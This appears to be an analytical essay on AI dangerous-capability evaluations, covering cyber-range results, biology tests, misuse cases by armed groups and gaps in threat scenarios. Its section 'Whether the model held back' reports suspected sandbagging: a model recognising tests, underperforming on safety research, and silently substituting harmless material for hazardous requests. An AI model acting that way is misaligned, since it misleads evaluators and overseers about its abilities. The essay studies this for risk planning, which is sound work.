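AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists reviewed the network's design, and nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* describes the network as belonging to a fictional company that does confidential commercial research. The model had to obtain an encrypted version of the system administrator's password.

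GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's hardest cybersecurity test in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it. The fastest run cost about $50, and a median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

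AISI had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so the public can't get the same performance from it. The network was smaller than a real company's and had no cloud services, ordinary users or security team monitoring it. But the National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was probably better protected than many real ones, and AISI regards the results as a minimum.

Zero Energy is less useful for comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. The older model was slower and more expensive, but it solved every run it finished, so the range was too easy to separate the two by success rate. Irregular, a security company that also tested the models, had some challenges that were too hard to separate them. Infobae reports that no model solved any of its 15 hardest. GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems in Irregular's tests, but thezvi reads the company's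 results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

That leaves OpenAI's own test on browser flaws, where the success rate rose by 22 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter model, came within 3 points of Astra, so the gain probably came from training that the two new models share rather than from size. The gain is large, but it comes from one test that the developer ran itself, so the contrast between rising hacking skill and flat biology skill in this release is weaker than it first appears.

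Hacking skill jumped more clearly one step earlier, between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Sol, OpenAI's main model in July 2026, failed Zero Energy every time, and Astra came out in September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for Sol. Scores also rose from 37.3% to 57.9% on a test of general work in a terminal, and from 18.1% to 41.4% on a test of office automation. Hacking improved along with other long computer tasks, as would be expected if h had gone up.

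### How GPT-6.2 Astra did at biology

Several groups tested GPT-6.2 Astra's biology skill before or around its release. SecureBio left out questions the model refused, so refusals don't explain its scores. Sequitur Research, another outside tester, had the model run a simulated laboratory.

| Biology test | Tester | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for the High threshold | OpenAI | Slightly lower |
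| Tests for the Critical threshold | OpenAI | Slightly higher overall |
| Virology questions (VCT and a revised version) | SecureBio | About 61% on each, up about 3 points |
| Questions on human pathogens | SecureBio | Modestly higher |
| Questions on molecular biology and on very specialised topics | SecureBio | Lower |
| Multi-step task on the screening of DNA orders | SecureBio | 69.8%, down from 72.8% |
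| Simulated laboratory work | Sequitur Research | Large improvement, according to thezvi |

The 3-point rise in virology is weak evidence of improvement, because versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that differed only in their safeguards varied by about as much, scoring from about 59% to 62% on the VCT. All of them scored far above the human experts' 21.6%.

Sequitur's result stands out, and its test was also unlike the others. As Turner describes it, the model had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own results, which would take weeks in a real laboratory. It planned the experiment, operated simulated instruments and recovered from mistakes with no help after the start. Sequitur and SecureBio can both be right, because success in Sequitur's test depended heavily on planning and persistence, which hacking also requires, while SecureBio's question sets depend mostly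 on knowledge.

The screening task doesn't fit this explanation, because it also involves many steps at a computer, yet the score went down. The drop was small, and there were few tests of this kind. A simulated laboratory also leaves out the unwritten skills without which real experiments fail, and OpenAI hasn't yet set a threshold for a worrying score on Sequitur's test.

OpenAI also had two experts in pandemic science test whether a version of the model without safeguards could come up with ideas for new threats. They judged it weak at combining known biology into anything new, so a model can be good at carrying out a long task but poor at thinking of one.

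### Whether the model held back

thezvi thinks the best explanation for the uneven biology results is that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the tests and did worse on purpose, or at least tried less hard. This matters for any comparison of fields. If the model held back in biology but not in hacking, the gap between the two would come from its behaviour under test and not from its skill.

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. During the screening task, SecureBio found that an early version sometimes replaced the hazardous material in a request with something harmless and continued without openly refusing. Removing refusals from the scores would not correct for these substitutions.

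The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done something similar in AI safety research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi cites an OpenAI experiment with matched coding tasks. Astra met about 16% of the grading criteria when the work looked like ordinary AI research, and about 10% when it looked like safety research. Its written reasoning usually contained no decision to do badly. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said the company had no evidence that this was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse them outright.

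Deliberate underperformance doesn't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because the model did very well on Sequitur's simulation and AISI's range, which were also tests. The model would have had to hold back on biology questions while doing its best at simulated biology and real hacking. Versions with different safeguards also scored about the same on the VCT, which is evidence against safeguards suppressing answers, at least on that test.

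More likely, the tests measured different skills, some of which hadn't changed much, and the model also avoided some hazardous tasks without saying so. Evaluators could check for this avoidance by pairing each hazardous question with a harmless one that experts find equally hard. If the difference in scores within pairs is larger for GPT-6.2 Astra than for older models, the model is probably performing below its ability on hazardous questions. Until someone runs this check, planners should treat its biology scores as a lower limit on its ability.

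### Fast and slow feedback

General capability may contribute to both skills, but models have recently improved faster at hacking than at biology. One likely reason is that hacking attempts can be checked faster. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by making many attempts and having each one checked. A computer can check an attempted attack within seconds, for example by seeing whether the model obtained secret text that only a successful attacker could read. Checking the result of an experiment on living cells takes longer because the experiment has to finish first.

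A model can get far more checked results from software tasks than from laboratory experiments. Suppose each attempt at a software task takes 15 minutes and a developer runs 1,000 machines at once. The model then gets 96,000 checked results a day. If a laboratory experiment takes two weeks and the developer can pay for 100 at a time, the model gets 2,600 results a year, and each costs far more.

Existing tests show the same imbalance. Two of the hacking benchmarks that Epoch AI used contain 898 and 1,507 real software flaws. Bio-Probe, OpenAI's test of how well models predict experimental results, has only 21 results.

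Fast checks can improve a model's hacking even if its developer never trains it on hacking. Ordinary programming has the same fast checks, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and some of the skill carries over. That would reconcile Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview with a jump concentrated in security. On this reading, the company trained the model on code because code is useful and easy to check, and the gains showed up in hacking because it is the skill closest to programming.

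The explanation also predicts that AI skill will improve unevenly within biology. Skill in data analysis and parts of protein design, where a computer can score the answers, should improve about as fast as skill in programming, while skill in work that depends on living material should lag. OpenAI's protein research falls between the two, because OpenAI could test its models' designs computationally but needed experiments with a partner, Onava, to look for evidence that the proteins attached to anything. GPT-6.2 Astra's gain on Terminal-Bench-Science and its nearly flat virology scores fit the prediction, although Sequitur's result shows that AI can also improve quickly at simulated laboratory work.

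Automated laboratories could help close the gap by running more experiments at once, and better simulations could help by replacing some experiments. But a model trained in a simulation may learn the simulation's quirks instead of biology, so a developer would still have to check the results against real experiments. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology, so it evidently expects progress.

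Biology has received the most attention because its worst case is so severe, but the feedback explanation suggests that skills a computer can check are likely to improve first. For planners, scores in programming and long computer tasks are therefore a better early warning for hacking than biology scores are, and they may also give some warning for computational biology.

### Chaining

AI skill in hacking can matter to biology even if skill in one field doesn't improve skill in the other. Work in biology depends on data, tools and equipment that their owners protect with passwords. Someone with a very capable hacking model might steal unpublished research, copy an unreleased specialised biological model, or break into the software that runs laboratory machines.

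Every link in such a chain has to hold. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into a research network, a 30% chance of finding anything useful there, and a 5% chance of being able to use it. The chance of the whole chain working is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.15%. If a better model raises the chance of getting in to 90%, the total rises ninefold, to 1.35%. It can't exceed 1.5% without a change in one of the other steps, and the last one still needs somebody who can do the biology. (Real chains are messier, because an attacker who fails at one laboratory can try the next.)

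Zero Energy is relevant to the first link. Its simulated company did confidential research, and the model tried to get the administrator's password, which could give access to much of such a network. AISI didn't test whether the model could recognise valuable research once inside, or whether anyone could have used that research.

GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skill could make biological misuse easier even if its biology rating is entirely accurate, because biology tests don't capture this risk. The reverse risk, that skill in biology makes hacking easier, seems much less important, since few computer systems can be broken into using knowledge of biology.

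OpenAI's safeguards address part of the problem. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI loosens restrictions for a customer only within an approved field and purpose, so a security tester doesn't also get less restricted answers about biology. But a thief who uses one model to steal data can take that data to another model or a human expert for help with the biology.

Laboratories and their suppliers can stop an attack at the point of handover without knowing which model the attacker will use. The National Cyber Security Centre's advice after Zero Energy included disconnecting systems that don't need to be online. A laboratory machine that runs a job only after a staff member approves it in person gives the same kind of protection, provided the staff member understands the job.

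## Nuclear, conventional and other military uses

Even if a model that is good at biology turned out to be just as good at weapons engineering, the threat might hardly change, because a weapon also takes materials, practical skill, testing and an organisation that can coordinate the work. A model mostly supplies knowledge and work that can be done on a computer. How much that adds depends on the other obstacles, which are very different for a warhead and a drone.

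### What chatbots added in a laboratory

The best direct evidence on whether AI knowledge turns into practical ability comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, without the developers' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

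The five tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to choose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The judges didn't know who had used AI.

Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three central tasks, which was the main measure. That difference is well within the range of chance. Chatbot users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

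So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the tasks afterwards in a statistical model, which estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the help could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Chatbot users were also ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, which suggests that AI helped people get further without helping more of them finish.

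The chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. The organisers had chosen these models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. In a separate survey, specialists and forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would finish. A planner who used the benchmark scores to judge what a beginner could do with AI would also have expected too much.

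The trial can't show what a beginner could do with a 2026 model. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people have had another year to learn to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain materials or set up a place to work.

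### Chances that multiply

One of the trial's authors had already proposed a way to connect such results to the risk of an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, considers a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He splits it into six quantities:

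- how many people have a given level of scientific training
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share the authorities would catch or stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic could kill

Together these six numbers give an expected number of deaths per year. Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that this would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. Eleven outside experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% before the change and 0.6% after it. Righetti's 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after, so the totals are very uncertain. The model is more useful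 for showing which of the six numbers AI would change, and which ones people disagree about when they reach different totals.

The laboratory trial gives a rough check on the 10-point gain that Righetti assumed. Chatbot users finished slightly less often than the others, who finished 6.6% of the time, but the top of the 95% interval for that comparison would put chatbot users at about 17%. The trial therefore doesn't quite exclude a gain that large, even for mid-2025 models, although its tasks were easier than making a dangerous virus.

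A simpler four-stage model shows why the same AI help can matter much more in one field than in another. Each number is the chance of completing a stage, given success at all earlier stages.

| Stage | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Materials | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Practical work | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Organisation and use | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four stages | 0.015 | 0.000075 |
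| All four, with knowledge raised to 1 | 0.03 | 0.00015 |

The two fields differ only in how hard the materials are to get. If AI raises knowledge from 0.5 to 1, the chance of success doubles in both, so a headline that AI "doubles the risk" would be true of either. But the chance rises by 0.015 in the first field and by 0.000075 in the second, which is 200 times less. Perfect help with everything except materials would raise the chance to 0.2 in the first field and only 0.001 in the second.

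Better access to materials would change the second field much more. If AI helped someone raise the chance of getting them from 0.001 to 0.01, the total would go up tenfold, even with no gain in knowledge. A planner also has to consider the size of the harm. If a successful attack in the second field would do 200 times as much damage, doubling knowledge would add the same expected harm in both.

The numbers depend on the actor as well as the field. A government may be almost certain to obtain materials that a lone amateur never will, so an average across all attackers would describe neither accurately.

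### Nuclear and radiological weapons

For anyone but a state, the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon seems to be getting the material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large industrial plants to produce and which governments guard closely. An AI model that explained the physics perfectly would not remove that obstacle.

Governments also keep much of the design knowledge secret, so the training data of general-purpose models probably contains little of it. Skill in biology wouldn't make up for this, because the two fields share few facts. A biology score could therefore help predict nuclear skill only insofar as it reflects general capability.

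Engineers in a state that already has the material may be short of time instead, and a model that writes simulations or checks calculations could save them some. But they also have expert colleagues to ask, so they may gain less from a model's knowledge than an outsider would.

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and factories use such material, so it is easier to obtain than the fuel for a nuclear bomb, but the likely harm is far smaller than from a nuclear weapon. A planner who uses a single estimate for "nuclear and radiological" threats will therefore tend to misjudge both.

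Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's warheads, on software that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from ordinary ones. Government specialists know which questions should cause alarm. The software's accuracy measures how well the company recognises dangerous requests, but a planner can't infer from it how well the model would have answered them.

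Stage models also leave the size of the risk uncertain. Righetti points to two earlier estimates of nuclear terrorism, by Bunn and by Mueller, which used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions because experts chose different numbers.

### Conventional weapons

People who build rockets or drones often have the parts already but may be short of programmers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases from the company's investigations in which people used its Claude models for work on conventional weapons. Four involved weapons software, and the other two involved purchasing and intelligence.

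| User | What Claude helped with | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| Group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One live rocket test, which apparently failed |
| Chinese user, probably linked to an arms manufacturer | Specification and proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system | Documents and parts of the software |
| Russian freelancers | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
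| Chinese defence researcher | Software for choosing which radars and air defences to attack | Twelve versions, with a default scenario set in Taiwan |
| Purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau | Finding suppliers for goods with civilian and military uses | Requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier letters |
| Chinese intelligence writer | Research on microwave weapons and who supplies their parts | Briefings and a 23-page report for leaders |

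The Yemeni group went furthest. Anthropic doesn't name it, but The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* identifies it as the Houthi militia. The group used Claude in place of software engineers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Within hours of the rocket test, its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon.

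According to Anthropic, the users in the software cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. They were likely to succeed at the materials stage even without a chatbot, so they could apply programming help directly to the project. It is unclear how much Claude helped them. The conversations show that it did work that would otherwise have taken engineers' time, but there is no comparison with what the same people would have managed without it, and more code doesn't always make a weapon better.

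The Moscow purchasing manager used AI at the materials stage. Claude helped him look for intermediaries in other countries and draft enquiries that hid who the final customer was, as he tried to get around European trade controls. The goods included aircrew oxygen systems and magnetic field sensors, which ordinary companies sell. These are much easier to obtain than plutonium, but the case is still a reason for planners not to assume that AI helps only with the knowledge stage.

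Another case in the same report is a real example of chaining. A Russian espionage group used Claude throughout a hacking campaign against Ukrainian and European targets. It stole the complete software development kit for one drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. The group gained knowledge about weapons through hacking, a route that a test of weapons engineering would not have detected. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the stolen design in their own drone.

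None of this depended on biology. The skills involved were programming, document writing and searching, and a virology score measures none of them.

### Biological research

The people in the five biological cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. It considered their projects worrying because the results could serve a weapons programme as well as medicine, and because the users had hidden their locations.

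They mostly got help with planning and writing. In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked every request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals, but the filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help "primarily clerical". Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a complete application for poxvirus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. That is substantial help, but getting a result would still take several years of laboratory work.

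The remaining two projects involved toxins and went ahead largely unhindered. One used AI to build and optimise a collection of venom molecules, with the stated goal of finding new painkillers. As with the drug-discovery software MegaSyn, someone could use the same method to cause harm. The filters allowed the project because Anthropic had designed them to keep beginners away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and this project's users were experts working on new compounds.

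Unlike the novices in the laboratory trial, these scientists had the training. At least some also had laboratories, and the bird flu researcher's group probably had the virus. A weak model could add little to what they knew, and while a stronger one might save them months, these cases don't measure that. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence of covert use of its models by state-linked researchers, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

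Planners shouldn't draw conclusions from the counts of five biological cases and six weapons cases. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had detected on its own service, and it can't see what happens in a laboratory or on a test range. Intent is also easier to recognise in some requests than in others. Capital FM (2026) reports that someone asked Google's Gemini for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents, which is clearly not a medical request. A professional would be more likely to ask something that looks like ordinary research.

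### Boko Haram

Unlike the Anthropic cases, which come from the developer's side, a Cambridge study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, draws on accounts from inside an armed group. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Antonia Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members. They said both main factions had set up special units to put questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access. Jihadists from abroad had trained selected commanders to use the tools.

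Former members said the factions used chatbots to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Several described practical gains. One said the group used to send 200 fighters on an attack and had lost 60 of them, but learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. After losing 60 men, a commander might have changed his tactics without a chatbot. But 27 people described the same kind of organised use, which is good evidence that the group found the tools useful enough to spend money, equipment and some of its trained people on them.

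Press accounts differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. If the earlier dates are right, most of the interviewees were describing chatbots weaker than the ones that made little difference in the laboratory trial.

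Even weak chatbots could have helped Boko Haram because the group already had explosives, weapons, fighters and a chain of command. Some former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI stayed conventional. The stage model would predict this, although the group may also have had more immediate concerns.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Boko Haram interviews fit that forecast. Small improvements can still cause many deaths when a group attacks often. If AI made each of 100 attacks a year 10% more deadly, no single attack would look new, but the extra deaths would equal those from ten more attacks.

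### Testing models on military tasks

Some military work needs hardly any materials. For example, an intelligence analyst trying to learn where someone lives may find enough data online, and the main protection is the analyst time needed to go through it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of this kind of analysis and tests in which models wrote control software for simulated drones.

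| Model | Locating a photo (median error) | Locating a writer's home from posts (median error) | Simulated drone reaching a parked vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20.1 km | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 20.9 km | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26.4 km | 15% |

For comparison, the best players of a similar guessing game have a median error of 151 km, though they work from street scenes and can look around. In another test, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a collection of simulated social media posts that would take a person about two and a half hours just to read.

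The models did much worse on the drone tests in harder conditions. Across all nine settings, Opus 5 reached the target on 20% of launches and Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on 1.6%. No model could consistently solve the settings with a camouflaged or evading vehicle. The graphics were simpler than reality, and nobody built anything. But the models worked alone and without the internet, so a person working with them might get further. Anthropic didn't measure uplift, and it expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. It also expects AI to contribute to military breakthroughs, which might include what the research organisation RAND calls "wonder weapons", but these tests covered only familiar tasks.

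General capability explains part of the pattern, since Sonnet 5 did badly almost everywhere, but not all of it. Opus 5's errors on photos were almost five times as large as Mythos Preview's, yet it wrote the best drone software. Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' lead on photos to better vision and knowledge of the world, and Opus 5's lead on drones partly to how it worked. Opus 5 made smaller changes to its code and was the only model to build its own drone simulation for testing before a launch. Skill at one military task is an uneven guide to skill at another, so planners should expect a biology score to be an even weaker guide.

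These tests included no biology tasks, so they can't show directly whether models that are good at biology are also good at military work. Giving the five models biology tests would help, but the sample would still be small, and four of the models are from one company.

A model can also gain dangerous skills from training that has little to do with weapons or biology. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, of training their models on answers covertly collected from Claude. The collectors mainly wanted examples of reasoning, programming and long tasks. Anthropic found in experiments that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can become more dangerous in biology or hacking even when those answers contain little about either subject.

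That would be training transfer, with general reasoning as the source. The report gives no figures for it, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, so the claim needs an independent test. If the claim is correct, planners assessing what the next downloadable model could do in a military field should ask which stronger model it learned from. If so, leaving biology out of the training data would also not be much reassurance.

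## What threat scenarios leave out

Evaluators can only test a model for uses that someone has thought of, and a use that nobody has thought of usually has no safeguard either. Anthropic ran its photo-location and drone tests because someone had first imagined a person using a model in those ways.

### Parts and purposes

A full threat scenario has five parts: an actor, a capability, a pathway from that capability to an attack, a target, and the harm. For example, a criminal gang (actor) uses a model that finds software flaws (capability) to break into hospital networks through a supplier (pathway). The gang shuts down the hospitals in one region (target), delaying treatment for thousands of patients (harm).

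Some planners use scenarios to estimate a risk, as Righetti did for an engineered epidemic. AI developers use them to choose safeguards. Other planners use them to rehearse a response. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants act out a meeting of the US government's most senior security officials and recommend what to do about a sudden development in AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a transformed world.

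How much a missing scenario matters depends on what the scenarios are used for. A risk estimate that omits a threat is too low by the amount that threat would have added. A rehearsal can still help with threats it never mentions, because a hospital that has practised finding extra ventilators can do so whatever made the patients ill. But when developers use scenarios to decide which safeguards to build, a threat they leave out will face no safeguard unless one built for another threat happens to cover it.

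### The Munich exercise

In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise for 14 senior leaders and experts about a fictional pandemic. It was their fifth joint exercise on biological threats. NTI had designed the 2020 exercise to find gaps in the world's ability to prevent and respond to these threats. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 scenario in enough detail to separate its parts.

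| Part | What the exercise fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | KILL-9, a well-resourced extremist group with trained microbiologists and virologists | Whether a group without scientists could have managed it |
| Capability | Specialised tools for predicting protein structures, assembling DNA fragments and predicting how a pathogen interacts with its host | How good the tools were, and how much they added to the members' own skill |
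| Pathway | The group poses as a biotechnology startup to get materials and equipment | Whether AI helped with the purchases, the laboratory work or the secrecy |
| Target | Several cities in the fictional country of Ankovia, then the world | What else the same tools could have helped to attack |
| Harm | More than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths | How much smaller the harm would have been without AI |

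The most important omission is uplift. KILL-9 already had virologists, and the scenario includes no comparison with what they could have done using ordinary methods. The death toll doesn't measure uplift either. It came from a standard mathematical model of disease spread, with figures drawn largely from real outbreaks of a related virus, so the AI tools' capability affects it only through the virus's properties.

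The scenario also didn't give general-purpose models a definite role in the attack, but several participants imagined a user describing a goal to a language model, which would then direct the biological tools and a robotic laboratory. This would be chaining, a different threat from the one in the script.

The AI capability chosen for the scenario shaped which safeguards the participants considered. They compared six kinds, all meant to prevent misuse of biological design tools. Their favorite was "managed access", which requires users of the most powerful tools to show first that they are legitimate. They liked controls on training data least, mainly because so much biological data is already public. If KILL-9 had instead used a general-purpose model to steal unpublished research, managed access to protein-design tools would have done little to stop it. Managed access might also have failed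 to stop KILL-9 as written, since the group had already passed itself off as a startup.

Severance and colleagues argue that their example represents "a much broader array of potential AI-enabled biological threats". This is fair for threats that need similar tools and supplies, and KILL-9 had also drafted a plan to use a different virus. They don't claim that the example represents anything outside biology, and a ministry that ran only this exercise would have no reason to think about hacking or drones.

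### The sum and its remainder

A planner with several scenarios can add them up:

R = Σ pᵢcᵢ + U

R is the total expected harm in a year. For each listed scenario i, pᵢ is the chance that it happens that year and cᵢ is the average harm if it does. U is the remaining expected harm, from everything not on the list.

Suppose the list has three scenarios. In a given year, one has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 20 people, another has a 1% chance and would kill 1,000, and the last has a 0.1% chance and would kill 100,000. They contribute 2, 10 and 100 expected deaths, or 112 in all. If the planner reports 112 as the total risk, she has set U, the expected deaths from unlisted events, to zero, whether or not she believes it is. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance of an unlisted event that would kill 10,000 people on average. Then U is 50, the total is 162, and her figure leaves out 31%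 of the risk.

U may be tiny, but setting it to exactly zero assumes that the list of threats is complete, which few planners would defend. Many reports acknowledge in the introduction that other threats exist, but then rank their options using only the listed ones. This sets U to zero, so the acknowledgement has no effect on the ranking.

Besides unlisted capabilities, threat scenarios can leave out a listed capability in the hands of an unlisted actor, or a familiar attack on an unfamiliar target. Planners can reduce the last two gaps by writing variations on the scenarios they have, but that doesn't work for a capability nobody has thought of.

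### Whether unlisted capabilities add much

The case for thinking that unlisted capabilities make up a sizeable part of U goes like this:

1. Threat scenarios describe only some of the capabilities that AI models have or will soon have.
2. General-purpose models gain skill in fields that nobody singled out.
3. Some of that skill could do great harm.
4. So plans built only on the listed scenarios understate the risk.

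Threat scenarios cover only some capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), for instance, singles out "capable AI hackers and virologists" as what would help rogue actors cause a catastrophe. These two broad categories may leave out less than fifty detailed scenarios would, since "hacking" includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. But an evaluator can't test hacking in general. She has to pick particular tasks, so her tests leave out some of the capabilities that the broad category covers.

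The claim that models gain skill in fields nobody singled out has weaker support than it seems. Anthropic says that neither Claude Mythos Preview's hacking nor Claude Opus 4.7's reading of NMR spectra came from special training, but planners had already named hacking and chemistry as fields to watch. These cases show that a developer can be surprised by how much skill a model has in a watched field, but neither is a case of dangerous skill in a field that no planner had named. Such cases would be hard to find even if they existed, because people mostly discover a skill by testing for it.

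Whether to expect them depends on which kind of transfer holds.

| Relation | Where an unlisted capability would come from |
|---|---|
| Common cause | Better general reasoning, which raises skill in every field that needs it, named or not |
| Training transfer | Training in some other field, with an effect that depends on the training method |
| Shared subject matter | Fields that border on a listed one, which specialists can map in advance |
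| Method reuse | People who adapt a model; the original has no skill in the new field |
| Chaining | A new combination of skills, each of which may already be on the list |

Threat scenarios are most likely to miss dangerous skills if skills in different fields improve together from a common cause, because each more capable model then gets better at many things that nobody has listed. If developers instead build each skill separately, models will probably stay mediocre in fields that nobody singled out, because nobody paid to develop those skills. Even then, a company's customers may pay for a skill that no threat planner has recognised as dangerous.

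Method reuse and chaining don't depend on the claim, because people find the new use themselves, as two scientists did with MegaSyn and a Russian espionage group did when it stole a drone's software. Ten listed skills can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a list could include every dangerous skill and still omit most of the ways to combine them. Most combinations are useless, but nobody has checked them all. The argument is therefore stronger if it covers capabilities gained by the people using models as well as by the models themselves.

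Most skills that threat lists leave out, such as solving crosswords, couldn't do great harm. As with listed skills, the most worrying cases are those where an actor already has the materials and organisation, or can do the whole job on a computer. People who write threat lists tend to start with the worst cases they can think of, so whatever they miss may be less severe on average.

Engineers have missed serious dangers in systems they had examined carefully. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives examples. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. In both cases the experts knew the technology well but overlooked a way it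 could fail, and experts assessing AI may not even know what it can do.

A plan that leaves out the risk from unlisted capabilities can still overstate the total risk if it exaggerates the scenarios on its list, and this may well happen. Slovic and colleagues point out that merely discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more likely. They cite the scientists who first raised the remote dangers of recombinant DNA and came to regret it as the public debate grew more lurid. However, a plan built only on the list will give unlisted capabilities too small a share of attention and money.

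### The missing branches of a fault tree

Planners could in principle correct for an incomplete list by keeping its gaps in mind, but people did this badly in experiments. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes a study that used a fault tree, a diagram that groups the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. Some students saw the full tree, which had six branches and a category called "All Other Problems". Others saw the tree with three of those branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the main categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

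The researchers later repeated the study with car mechanics, and Slovic and colleagues give the results for both groups. If people had fully adjusted for the missing branches, they would have added to "other" everything people assigned to those branches when they could see them.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share with full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
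| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
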